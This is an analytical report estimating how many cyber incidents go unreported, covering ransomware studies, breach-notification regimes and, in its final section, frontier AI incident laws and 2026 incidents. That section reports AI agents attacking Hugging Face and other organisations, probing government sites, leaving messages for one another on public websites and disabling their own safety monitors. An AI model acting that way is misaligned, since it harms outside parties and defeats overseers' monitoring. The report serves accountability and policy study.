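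The paper's comparison of models lists exactly 72 for this model and 81 for the main one. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figures for medium and small companies, 111 and 1,182. The comparison therefore lists totals, but the paper's main results treat 81 as the number of unseen attacks and add the 57 again. Fitting the main model to the published counts confirms that 81 is a total. The fit gives 24 unseen attacks for large companies, 43 for medium and 2,041 for small, for totals of 81, 131 and 2,373.

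| Company size | Corrected total | Share seen on any list | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 81 (55–123) | 71% | 59% |
| Medium | 131 (98–190) | 67% | 57% |
| Small | 2,373 (1,273–7,057) | 14% | 13% |

For larger companies, the correction lowers the study's implied share of attacks that never reached the police from about two-thirds to a little over 40%. The figures for small companies hardly change, because the observed attacks are such a small part of the total.

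The intervals are wide, and they don't include the uncertainty about which model is right. Allowing a direct link between police reports and leak pages raises the totals to 169 for large companies and 274 for medium ones, and lowers the share of attacks reported to the police to 28% and 27%. This version scores slightly better than the main model on one standard measure of fit, but worse on another that penalises complexity more heavily. The researchers reject the higher totals because they fall to 81 and 130 when small companies are excluded. Across the six models compared, the share reported to the police ranges from about 27% to 68% for these two groups.

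Meurs and colleagues also say their results agree with a Statistics Netherlands survey, in which 4.0% of large companies reported a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022. But they compare these yearly rates with an interval of 2.1% to 4.7% that covers all four years. With the corrected total, the risk for a large company is about 0.8% a year, roughly a quarter of the survey's average.

The survey may count attempted attacks, or companies affected by an attack on a supplier, both of which the study excluded. Its figures are also hard to reconcile with the police data. Almost half of the surveyed large companies that had been attacked said they had told the police. The Netherlands has about 2,600 large companies, so the survey's figures imply around 40 police reports a year, but the study's police list has only 48 in four years. The survey's much higher attack rate is therefore weak evidence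 that the three lists missed most attacks.

The finding that small companies report less is better supported. In the same survey, 25% of small companies said they had told the police, compared with 43% of medium and 48% of large ones. Meurs and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found only 3% to 5% of victims reported Deadbolt, a type of ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses.

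### A Swiss estimate from police records alone

In *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026) tried to estimate unreported cybercrime without overlapping lists. The paper, a preliminary version presented at the 2026 American Economic Association meeting, uses police records from two Swiss cantons. Companies reported 1,285 incidents in St. Gallen from 2016 to 2023 and 360 in Zug from 2016 to 2024. In an average month, about 0.03% of companies in St. Gallen and 0.01% in Zug reported an incident.

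Those figures combine the share of companies attacked with the share of attacks reported. To separate the two, the researchers used instruments, which are variables that should affect one but not the other. Their instrument for attacks is a score in which a company gets points for being a retailer, for selling online, and for each month in the Covid-19 home-working period. The instrument for reporting is a similar score, with points for features such as being a limited company or listed on the stock exchange, and for new data protection and security laws. A second version of the model adds company size to the attack score.

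| Canton | Companies attacked per month, first version | Companies attacked per month, with company size | Share unknown to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Gallen | 17.9% (11.3–55.6%) | 10.8% (5.7–41.5%) | 99.7–99.8% |
| Zug | 9.8% (7.0–17.2%) | 2.4% (1.4–4.4%) | 99.6–99.9% |

These figures follow the paper's results section, because its introduction assigns two of them to the wrong canton.

The monthly rates are far higher than the Dutch ones partly because Swiss statistics define cybercrime much more broadly, as any offence with a digital component. Nationally, 53% of such offences in 2023 were fraud, another 17% were computer fraud, and only 4% were the unauthorised obtaining of data. A fake order at an online shop can count, and a shop might receive several in a month. Retailers make up 8% of St. Gallen's companies but 42% of its reported incidents. Ransomware is much rarer, and it is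 harder to ignore because it can stop a company's work.

But the definition probably doesn't explain a hidden share above 99%. Surveys of online fraud in four countries, which Meurs and colleagues cite, found that roughly 12% to 14% of cases reached the police. At those rates, St. Gallen's records would imply that about 0.3% of companies were attacked each month, rather than 11% or 18%.

A more basic problem is that the instruments can't establish the overall level of attacks. Suppose retailers report incidents three times as often as other companies, and being a retailer affects the chance of being attacked but not the chance of reporting an attack. Then retailers are attacked three times as often, but the rates could be 30% and 10%, or 0.3% and 0.1% if companies reported a correspondingly larger share of attacks. The model's estimate of the level depends on the assumption that the probabilities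 follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and nothing in the police records shows that this assumption is right.

The instruments are also doubtful. Limited companies, for example, tend to be larger, so they may be attacked more often as well as reporting more. The researchers tested whether each instrument affected only its intended factor. The test statistics ranged from 31 to 145, and anything above 6.63 indicates a problem, so the researchers advise caution.

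Another difficulty is that companies registered in other cantons made 74% of the reports in St. Gallen, and the researchers had no list of all the outside companies that did business there. They included only those that had reported an incident, then gave each of them an extra point on the reporting score. As a result, the score depends partly on the outcome itself.

The Swiss records show that police hear of very few incidents, but don't provide a reliable estimate of how many companies kept quiet. The 99% figure shouldn't be applied to ransomware or other serious intrusions.

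### A victim list from the attackers

In July 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals. For about seven months it watched the group's attacks and gave victims the keys to unlock their files. When the US government announced the operation on 26 January 2023, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. A count based on those reports would have missed the other 80% or so.

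Evidence from inside a criminal group is unusually good because it doesn't depend on victims' willingness to talk. To collect ransoms, the group has to track whom it has attacked and which key unlocks which system. Its records should therefore include victims who paid quietly. Leak pages often miss these victims, and they may not appear on any of the lists used for capture-recapture. The group also has less reason to exaggerate in its private records than on a public website. With a nearly complete list of victims, the FBI could check how many had reported the attack, without assuming that different lists were independent.

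The 20% is still a rounded figure from a press conference. Wray did not give the number of victims it was based on or explain what counted as a report. Hive attacked organisations in more than 80 countries, and the FBI may not have known about every report to a foreign police force, so the true share may be higher. Some victims might also have come forward later if the FBI hadn't contacted them first.

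The Hive figure also covers just one group over a few months. It is well below the Dutch estimates for medium and large companies, but a group with mostly small victims could produce a figure near 20% even at the Dutch rates. Bellert and colleagues cite an older US Department of Justice estimate that 15% of cyber incidents are reported, which is close to the Hive figure but covers a much wider range of incidents.

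### Who was supposed to be told

All three estimates concern reports to the police or other law enforcement, which victims generally had no legal duty to make.

| Estimate | Share reported | Recipient | General duty to tell the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ransomware, large and medium companies | 57–59% (34–35% as published) | Police | No |
| Dutch ransomware, small companies | About 13%, unreliable | Police | No |
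| Swiss cybercrime | Under 0.5%, unreliable | Cantonal police | No |
| Hive ransomware | About 20% | Law enforcement | No |

Some of these victims had to report to an authority other than the police. Dutch companies had to report many breaches of personal data to the data protection authority. In Switzerland, a similar duty to notify the federal data protection commissioner took effect in September 2023, near the end of the study period. Operators of critical infrastructure there have had to report cyberattacks only since April 2025. A company missing from the police records may therefore have met all its legal obligations. The estimates measure how often victims chose to contact the police, not how often they broke a reporting law or hid an attack from everyone.

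The United States is preparing a much broader reporting duty under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but it is not yet in force. Reports would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, and the final provisions and effective date were unknown, according to *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (MeriTalk, 2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

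Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Under the rule, covered organisations would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The proposed version would require them to report a payment even if the attack was too minor to need its own report (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). This could reveal many of the victims who pay without reporting it.

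CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. However, most small businesses would be exempt, and the Dutch evidence suggests they are the least likely to report an attack voluntarily. CIRCIA could therefore give the government a much fuller picture of attacks on larger companies while leaving most attacks on small ones unreported. The public count might still barely change because of the limits on publishing the reports.

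## How much a voluntary regime conceals

The most direct evidence of what organisations don't disclose comes from regulators that received breach reports both when reporting was voluntary and after it became compulsory. Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada each made reporting compulsory in 2018. In each country the same office counted the reports before and after the change, so the comparison doesn't depend on what journalists noticed or which notices a state published.

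### Three regulators, before and after

Since 22 February 2018, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act have had to notify the people affected and the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), of any breach likely to cause serious harm. The OAIC received 114 voluntary reports in the year to June 2017, according to its *Annual report 2017–18*. The quarterly figures in its *Notifiable Data Breaches Quarterly Statistics Report* (2019) add up to 964 compulsory reports in the year from April 2018, 8.5 times as many.

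A different figure circulates widely. ECD Online's *One third of data breaches caused by human error* reports a 712% rise over the previous twelve months, which would be a ratio of 8.1. That can't be right, because no whole number of earlier reports gives a 712% increase to 964, or to 1,132, the total for all notifications that year according to Beatty and Payne (2019), in *OAIC releases its 12-month Notifiable Data Breaches report*. But 1,132 is 712% *of* 159. Probably someone compared all the notifications with 159 voluntary ones from the year to March 2018, and should have written "a 612% increase". A baseline of 159 is plausible because it falls between the 114 voluntary reports in the year to June 2017 and the 174 in the year to June 2018. The ratio of the 964 compulsory reports to those 159 is 6.1.

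Since 1 November 2018, businesses covered by Canada's federal privacy law have had to report any breach that poses a "real risk of significant harm" to individuals. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2019) received 680 reports in the first year, six times as many as in the same period a year earlier, which implies an earlier total of about 113. *Early numbers from privacy commissioners on mandatory breach reporting* (Contant, 2019) cites an official from the office as saying that voluntary reports had levelled off at around 100 a year.

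In the United Kingdom the duty came with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation on 25 May 2018. Its threshold is lower, since an organisation must report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Security Magazine's *Since GDPR, more than 14,000 personal data breach reports received* gives around 14,000 reports up to 1 May 2019, compared with 3,300 in the year from April 2017. The first period is about three weeks short of a year, so the full-year equivalent is roughly 14,900, or 4.5 times the earlier count. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *ICO publishes first annual report since GDPR's implementation* gives 13,840 reports compared with 3,311, a ratio of 4.2 without adjusting for the length of the period.

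| Country | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports | Count ratio | Minimum hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, earlier baseline | 114 (July 2016–June 2017) | 964 (April 2018–March 2019) | 8.5 | 88% |
| Australia, later baseline | 159 (April 2017–March 2018, inferred) | 964 (April 2018–March 2019) | 6.1 | 84% |
| Canada | About 113 (November 2017–October 2018) | 680 (November 2018–October 2019) | 6.0 | 83% |
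| United Kingdom | About 3,300 (April 2017–March 2018) | About 14,900 a year (from 25 May 2018) | 4.5 | 78% |

Britain has the smallest ratio even though it has the lowest threshold, probably because British organisations were already reporting a lot. They sent about 50 reports a year per million people, compared with about 3 in Canada. Part of that gap arises because the Canadian law covers only businesses, while the health sector sent the largest share of British reports, 37%, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO receives record number of breach notifications*. The British baseline also wasn't purely voluntary, because European law had required telecoms providers to report breaches since 2009 (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*).

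### From two counts to a hidden share

The last column of the table uses the floor from the first section, which equals the true hidden share only if organisations report everything the law requires. They surely don't, and a small extension of the formula accounts for incomplete reporting.

Let *N* be the number of incidents in a year that meet the legal definition and that organisations have detected. (Breaches that nobody noticed are outside this *N*, because no reporting duty can reach them.) Organisations report *V* of these incidents when reporting is voluntary and *M* when it is compulsory. If *M* is only a fraction *r* of *N*, then *N* equals *M* divided by *r*, and

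$$\text{hidden share} = 1 - \frac{V}{N} = 1 - \frac{rV}{M}$$

With perfect compliance *r* is 1, and the formula goes back to the floor. Otherwise the hidden share is higher.

An invented country receives 100 voluntary reports a year, then 800 a year once reporting is compulsory. If compliance is perfect, there were 800 incidents a year, and 700 of them (88%) went unreported under the voluntary regime. If organisations report only half of what they should, there were 1,600 incidents, and 1,500 (94%) went unreported. The hidden share rises by only six points, but the number of hidden incidents more than doubles. When compulsory reports outnumber voluntary ones by this much, an analyst who badly misjudges the compliance rate, *r*, can still get the hidden share roughly right, but not the number of incidents.

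### How much goes unreported under a duty

The best evidence on *r* comes from the Netherlands, where reporting has been compulsory since January 2016. For *Bescherming gegeven?*, an official evaluation of the Dutch rules, Winter, Drouen and colleagues (2022) sent a questionnaire to about 2,000 data protection officers, the staff responsible for their organisations' privacy compliance, and 190 replied. The 81 organisations that gave figures for 2019 reported 27% of their breaches to the regulator. In 2020 the share was 24%.

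The regulator objected, correctly, that the law doesn't require organisations to report every breach, so 27% isn't a direct measure of *r*. If these organisations reported only breaches the law covered, *r* would be 54% if it covered half of their breaches, and as low as 27% only if it covered all of them. But organisations that have a data protection officer and answer a survey on privacy law are probably more careful than most, so *r* could be lower elsewhere.

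The evaluation's figure for hacking is more worrying. In 2021 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre announced that attackers had broken into at least 1,200 Microsoft Exchange email servers in the country. In the following weeks the regulator received 75 breach reports involving Exchange, or about one for every 16 servers (6%). The true reporting rate must be higher, because some organisations run several servers and a break-in doesn't always expose personal data, but those two factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

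Large companies have also broken the duty outright. Hackers got into Uber's data store in October 2016 and could reach the details of 57 million customers and drivers, including 174,000 in the Netherlands. Uber paid the person who contacted it about the weakness $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet. It told the Dutch regulator only in November 2017, after new management learned of the breach, and was later fined €600,000.

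Winter and colleagues think the regulator gives organisations little reason to report breaches. It concentrates on breaches that organisations have reported, and when it fined the airline Transavia, it gave no credit for prompt reporting. More than half of the officers who answered a question about the regulator's usual response said they had received no response. An organisation that stays silent is unlikely to be caught.

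Most of the evidence from outside the Netherlands is opinion. Canada's deputy privacy commissioner suggested to IT World Canada that even the compulsory reports might cover only a small share of breaches. Canadian businesses must keep a record of every breach for at least two years, including those too minor to report, and his office can inspect the records. Comparing the records with the reports would give a direct estimate of *r* for the businesses inspected, at least for breaches they had written down. The office had finished its first inspection by October 2019 but was still analysing the results.

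If *r* were as low as 27% in the other three countries, the hidden shares in the table would rise to between 94% and 97%.

### Reports that the law did not require

So far every correction has pushed the estimate up. Over-reporting pushes it down, because *M* then includes incidents that don't meet the definition.

The European regulation encourages over-reporting. An organisation has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to report it, often before it knows how serious the breach is, and it can send the details later. Hunton Andrews Kurth, a law firm, thought it clear that British organisations were over-reporting, but did not estimate by how much. The British regulator closed 82% of reports without further action, according to Bevan Brittan's *The ICO releases its annual report amidst announcements of intentions to fine* (2019), but this figure is not a reliable measure of over-reporting.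 The regulator closed those reports because the organisation had protective measures in place or was already dealing with the breach, which can be true of a serious breach as well as a trivial one.

Small breaches aren't proof of over-reporting either. In the Netherlands, 63% of the reports in 2018 involved data sent to the wrong person, and 58% affected a single individual, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also received many more reports of breaches affecting one person, and said that reporting them was correct because one person can suffer significant harm. Better evidence of over-reporting is that the Dutch law of 2016 could treat a security weakness as a breach if the organisation couldn't rule out that someone had exploited it. IAPP expects the 2018 total to include a fair number of these cases.

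Comparing countries under the same regulation shows how much reporting habits matter. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues calculated the number of reports per 100,000 firms:

| Country | Reports per 100,000 firms |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 15,417 |
| Ireland | 8,282 |
| Denmark | 7,637 |
| Germany | 3,026 |
| United Kingdom | 906 |
| France | 285 |
| Spain | 108 |

Dutch firms can't plausibly have 143 times as many breaches as Spanish ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that organisations in the high-reporting countries may detect more breaches, or may over-report because their culture is more cautious. Organisations in the low-reporting countries may also be ignoring the law. The British rate is only 6% of the Dutch one, so if over-reporting is widespread in Europe, Britain is probably not where it is most common.

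Australia's regulator counted 168 reports, in addition to the 964 compulsory ones, about incidents that fell below the threshold or involved organisations outside the Privacy Act, according to Technology Decisions' *NDB report*. They made up 15% of all notifications. The ratio of 6.1 already excludes them from *M*, but the 159 voluntary reports probably included some of the same kind. Removing 15% of the 159 as well would raise the ratio to 7.1 and the minimum hidden share from 84% to 86%.

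Over-reporting has to be very common to lower the minimum hidden share by much. If half of the 800 compulsory reports in the invented example were unnecessary, only 400 would count towards *M*, and the minimum would fall from 88% to 75%. If organisations also failed to report half of the incidents they should have, the two errors would cancel and the hidden share would return to 88%. In the British case, about 56% of the reports would have to be unnecessary before the minimum fell to 50%.

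### Why the Dutch rise is a warning

*M* can also rise because a law widens its definition, because publicity reminds organisations of their duty, or because breaches become more common. The Dutch count shows how large these effects can be without any move from voluntary to compulsory reporting.

| Year | Reports to the Dutch regulator |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,693 |
| 2017 | 10,009 |
| 2018 | 20,881 |
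| 2019 | 26,956 |
| 2020 | 23,976 |
| 2021 | 24,866 |

These figures come from the official evaluation, although Computable gives 5,849 for 2016. Reports more than doubled in 2018, the year the European regulation took effect. Reporting had already been compulsory for two years, so it would be wrong to attribute the increase to compulsion and conclude that voluntary reporting had hidden at least 52% of breaches. From 2016 to 2019 the count grew by a factor of 4.7, slightly more than in Britain.

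The definition of a reportable breach widened in 2018. The earlier Dutch duty covered breaches that had serious adverse consequences for the protection of personal data, or a considerable chance of them (Tweede Kamer, 2017). Under the European regulation, a breach needs only to carry some likely risk. But the wider definition can't explain the whole rise, because reports were increasing before the regulation took effect. Organisations sent in about 41 a day earlier that year, about 50% more than the 27 a day in 2017. IAPP counts about 15,000 reports in 2018 after the regulation took effect, which works out to 68 a day. The regulator attributed the sharp increase in the second quarter to media attention.

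The 11% fall in total reports in 2020 occurred mainly because debt collection agencies changed how they worked and sent far fewer payment reminders to the wrong people. Reports about hacking, malware and phishing rose by 30% in the same year, so the total is a poor guide to the number of serious intrusions.

Publicity seems to have affected the British count too. Organisations sent in 360 to 390 reports a month before the regulation and 1,700 in June 2018, the first full month under it. The average for the first eleven months was about 1,250, so the initial burst faded. British reports had already been growing before the regulation, and by one count they rose 29% in a year, from 2,447 to 3,156. If this reflected real growth in breaches that continued for another year, the British ratio falls to 3.5 and the minimum hidden share to just over 70%. If organisations were instead reporting more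 to prepare for the new law, the ratio needs no correction.

The objection that breaches themselves were increasing is weaker in the other two countries. Canadian voluntary reports had levelled off before the law changed. In Australia, the OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all-time high in 2025* gives 1,205 reports for 2025, only 25% more than in the scheme's first four full quarters. Breaches are unlikely to have multiplied by six in the year the law changed and then grown so little over the next seven years. Unlike Dutch reports, Australian reports also didn't climb over the first year.

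### Setting the estimates side by side

The next table puts these results beside the American evidence and the police-reporting estimates from earlier sections.

| What was counted | Who was told | Was there a duty? | Implied hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data breaches likely to cause serious harm, Australia | Privacy regulator | No, then yes | At least 84–88% |
| Personal-data breaches with a real risk of significant harm, Canada | Privacy regulator | No, then yes | At least 83% |
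| Personal-data breaches carrying a risk to people, United Kingdom | Data protection regulator | Mostly no, then yes | At least 78%, or just over 70% allowing for growth |
| Breaches on US public lists, 2005–2017 | The public | No, then yes, with published notices | At least 30% |
| Breaches on a US national list, 2015 | The public | Yes, in nearly every state | 38% of what the strictest law would reveal |
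| Material incidents at US listed companies | Investors | Yes | No usable estimate |
| Ransomware at medium and large Dutch companies | Police | No | 41–43% |
| Hive ransomware | Law enforcement | No | About 80% |

The percentages in the last column cannot be meaningfully averaged, because some are minimums and others are estimates. They are also shares of different things. The 38% comes from comparing one compulsory regime with a projection of a stricter one, while the Australian figure comes from comparing voluntary reports with compulsory ones.

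The rows also differ in who received the reports, so an attack that a company reported to a privacy regulator but not to the police would count as reported in one row and hidden in another.

Taken separately, though, the rows support some rough ranges. Under a voluntary regime, the regulator probably does not learn of 70% to 95% of the personal-data breaches that organisations detect and that meet a legal threshold. The lower end is the British figure with growth removed, and the upper end assumes that organisations report only about a quarter to a third of what a duty requires. A figure near 90% seems most likely, since compliance was surely incomplete and growth can't easily explain the Australian and Canadian ratios. The range would be too high if most of the compulsory reports were unnecessary, but Australia, the only country that measured this, found no sign of it.

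In the United States, weak or missing notification laws seem to hide between 30% and 60% of the breaches that would become public under a strict law with published notices. The full hidden share must be higher, because some breaches would stay hidden even under such a law.

In most of the Dutch models, medium and large companies hide between 30% and 75% of ransomware attacks from the police. Small companies probably hide more, perhaps 80% or above, although the evidence for them is much weaker. These ranges may not apply when companies report to a regulator that could fine them for poor security.

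There is no defensible range for how many attacks stay hidden under a voluntary regime when they expose no personal data, such as the theft of a design or the sabotage of a factory. No regulator has counted these attacks the same way before and after reporting became compulsory, and the SEC's filing counts can't be used instead because companies decide for themselves what is material. These attacks may stay hidden more often than personal-data breaches. The Dutch regulator learns of some unreported breaches because the people affected complain, but customers have no such reason to complain when a design is stolen.

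## How incidents at frontier AI developers come to light

In 2026 the public learned of incidents at frontier AI developers mainly from the developers' announcements, journalists and, in the best-known case, the victim. Laws in California and the European Union already required developers to report some incidents to a government, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. But these laws cover few of the incidents that became public, and none requires anyone to publish the individual reports.

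### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or has started to. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

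- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

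A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

These definitions are narrow. Even the theft of the most capable model's weights would not trigger the reporting duty unless someone got hurt as a result. The same law's section on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that causes property damage or loss.

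Deception is the only one of the four that requires no actual harm, so a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) is reportable only if it involves deception. Even then, the developer has to judge whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which leaves it about as much discretion as the materiality test gives listed companies.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four-part definition but sets a shorter deadline. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

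The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the text, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice* also lists a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

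| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to health, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | No undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code |
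| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What is published | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

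New York's deadline is stricter in when it starts as well as in its length. It can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal decision, as companies can to some extent under the SEC's rule. The code's 15 days start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. The yearly summaries go to the governor and the legislature, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. In Europe, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on each model, where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. It does not list incident reports among the documents to be published. The code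 also defines a near miss separately from a serious incident, as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

California's summary may not even count every report that developers make. The state can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, and that rule need not require them to notify California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send it a copy of each report.

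California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both penalty clauses apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and these fines are small for companies of that size. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under these laws if they don't.

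Members of the public, as well as developers, can report an incident in either state. California protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a serious danger, and from 2027 its Attorney General must produce a separate anonymised summary of such reports.

### Reports filed so far

Outsiders can't tell whether any developer filed a report in California in 2026, because the reports are confidential and the law requires no summary before 2027. A lack of published reports therefore isn't evidence that no reportable incidents occurred, or that developers ignored the law.

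The one claim of a filing in Europe is second-hand. *AI incident reporting in customer service* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, cites Tech Times as reporting that OpenAI filed the first serious-incident report under the AI Act on 8 September. According to the post, OpenAI first detected the activity in its logs on 21 June. If those dates are right, OpenAI filed 79 days after detection, more than five times the longest deadline in the code. But the dates alone don't show that the report was late, because OpenAI may have detected the activity before it knew that a serious incident had occurred.

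### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, AI programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had probably been responsible. The public therefore learned of the attack before OpenAI learned of its own probable role.

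Anthropic was next. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a fourth incident, which took place in January but which Anthropic did not find until August. Meta disclosed incidents in August, and in September Google confirmed events from May.

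The table lists these cases with others from the same year. A dash means the cited news reports and company statements give no date or name.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Victim or government told | Became public | First revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim already knew | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | – |
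| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | – | – | – | Early September | Reuters |
| OpenAI agents post on ten other websites | – | – | – | September | Reuters |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | – | – | September | OpenAI |
| Six further OpenAI cases | – | – | – | 17 September | OpenAI |
| Two OpenAI agents interfere with monitoring | 3 and 6 October | – | No outside victim | October | OpenAI |
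| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | – | September | Anthropic |
| Meta's cases | – | – | – | August | Meta |
| Google's case | May | – | – | September | – |

The column for discovery dates is among the emptiest, although it may be the most useful. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the developer missed an incident or kept quiet about it. Australia's government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI might have known for almost all of that time or for only a day. In Anthropic's January case, most of the delay was clearly a failure of detection, since the company took about seven months to notice the incident and the announcement came only weeks later.

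The October cases surfaced much faster. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two incidents during internal coding work, which OpenAI made public within the same month. By then OpenAI had a procedure for such disclosures, but it was also under intense scrutiny, so it is hard to say how much the procedure contributed to the speed.

### How one disclosure led to others

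Several incidents in the table, including the January and April incidents at Anthropic and the May events at Google, took place before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it. Someone counting incidents on 15 July would have found none of these, because the developers had not announced them and nobody outside the companies had a reason to look for them.

The Hugging Face attack changed that. OpenAI told IT Pro that the attack had prompted a broader review of what its agents had been doing. The attack also made the subject newsworthy, and journalists began to find incidents that OpenAI had not mentioned. Reuters reported the German wiki incident in early September (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It then used reports from six independent investigators to identify ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another,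 including a chemistry teacher's site and a university's link shortener.

OpenAI explained that it had been dealing with the most serious cases first. According to IT Pro, the company treated the website messages as low-severity abuse, similar to spam, and said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. It also said that the AI community "does not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment". This explanation has some merit, because the agents had not hacked the ten sites, and announcing every unwanted comment on a wiki would make important cases harder to notice. But the owners of those sites might have wanted to know, and it is easier to judge whether an incident was minor once someone has published the details.

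On 17 September OpenAI released six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as ad hoc and cautioned that the six cases did not show how often such incidents happen. The caution was justified, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and nobody outside the company knows how many it was choosing from.

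The investigators could find the messages on the ten websites because the pages were public, and Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own systems. But the two October incidents happened entirely inside OpenAI, so no customer, victim or outside programmer could have noticed them. To learn of incidents like these, the public depends almost completely on the developer or on an employee willing to speak.

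### Searching old records

Anthropic is the only developer in these cases with a published figure for how much it searched. It scanned 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task, and found the first three incidents. These figures don't give a meaningful incident rate, because a single incident can spread over many transcripts and most of the tasks may have given the model no opportunity to reach an outside system.

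The scan found three of at least four incidents. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the searching because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

An independent second search would allow a capture-recapture estimate, like the one for Dutch ransomware. If a second search had found two of the original three incidents plus one new one, the estimated total would be 3 × 3 / 2, or 4.5. But numbers that small would make the estimate nearly worthless, and Anthropic made its August discovery while doing another task, not during a second search of the whole archive. The episode does suggest that preparing records for an outsider can turn up incidents that an internal review missed.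 Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they will commit to third-party monitoring, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

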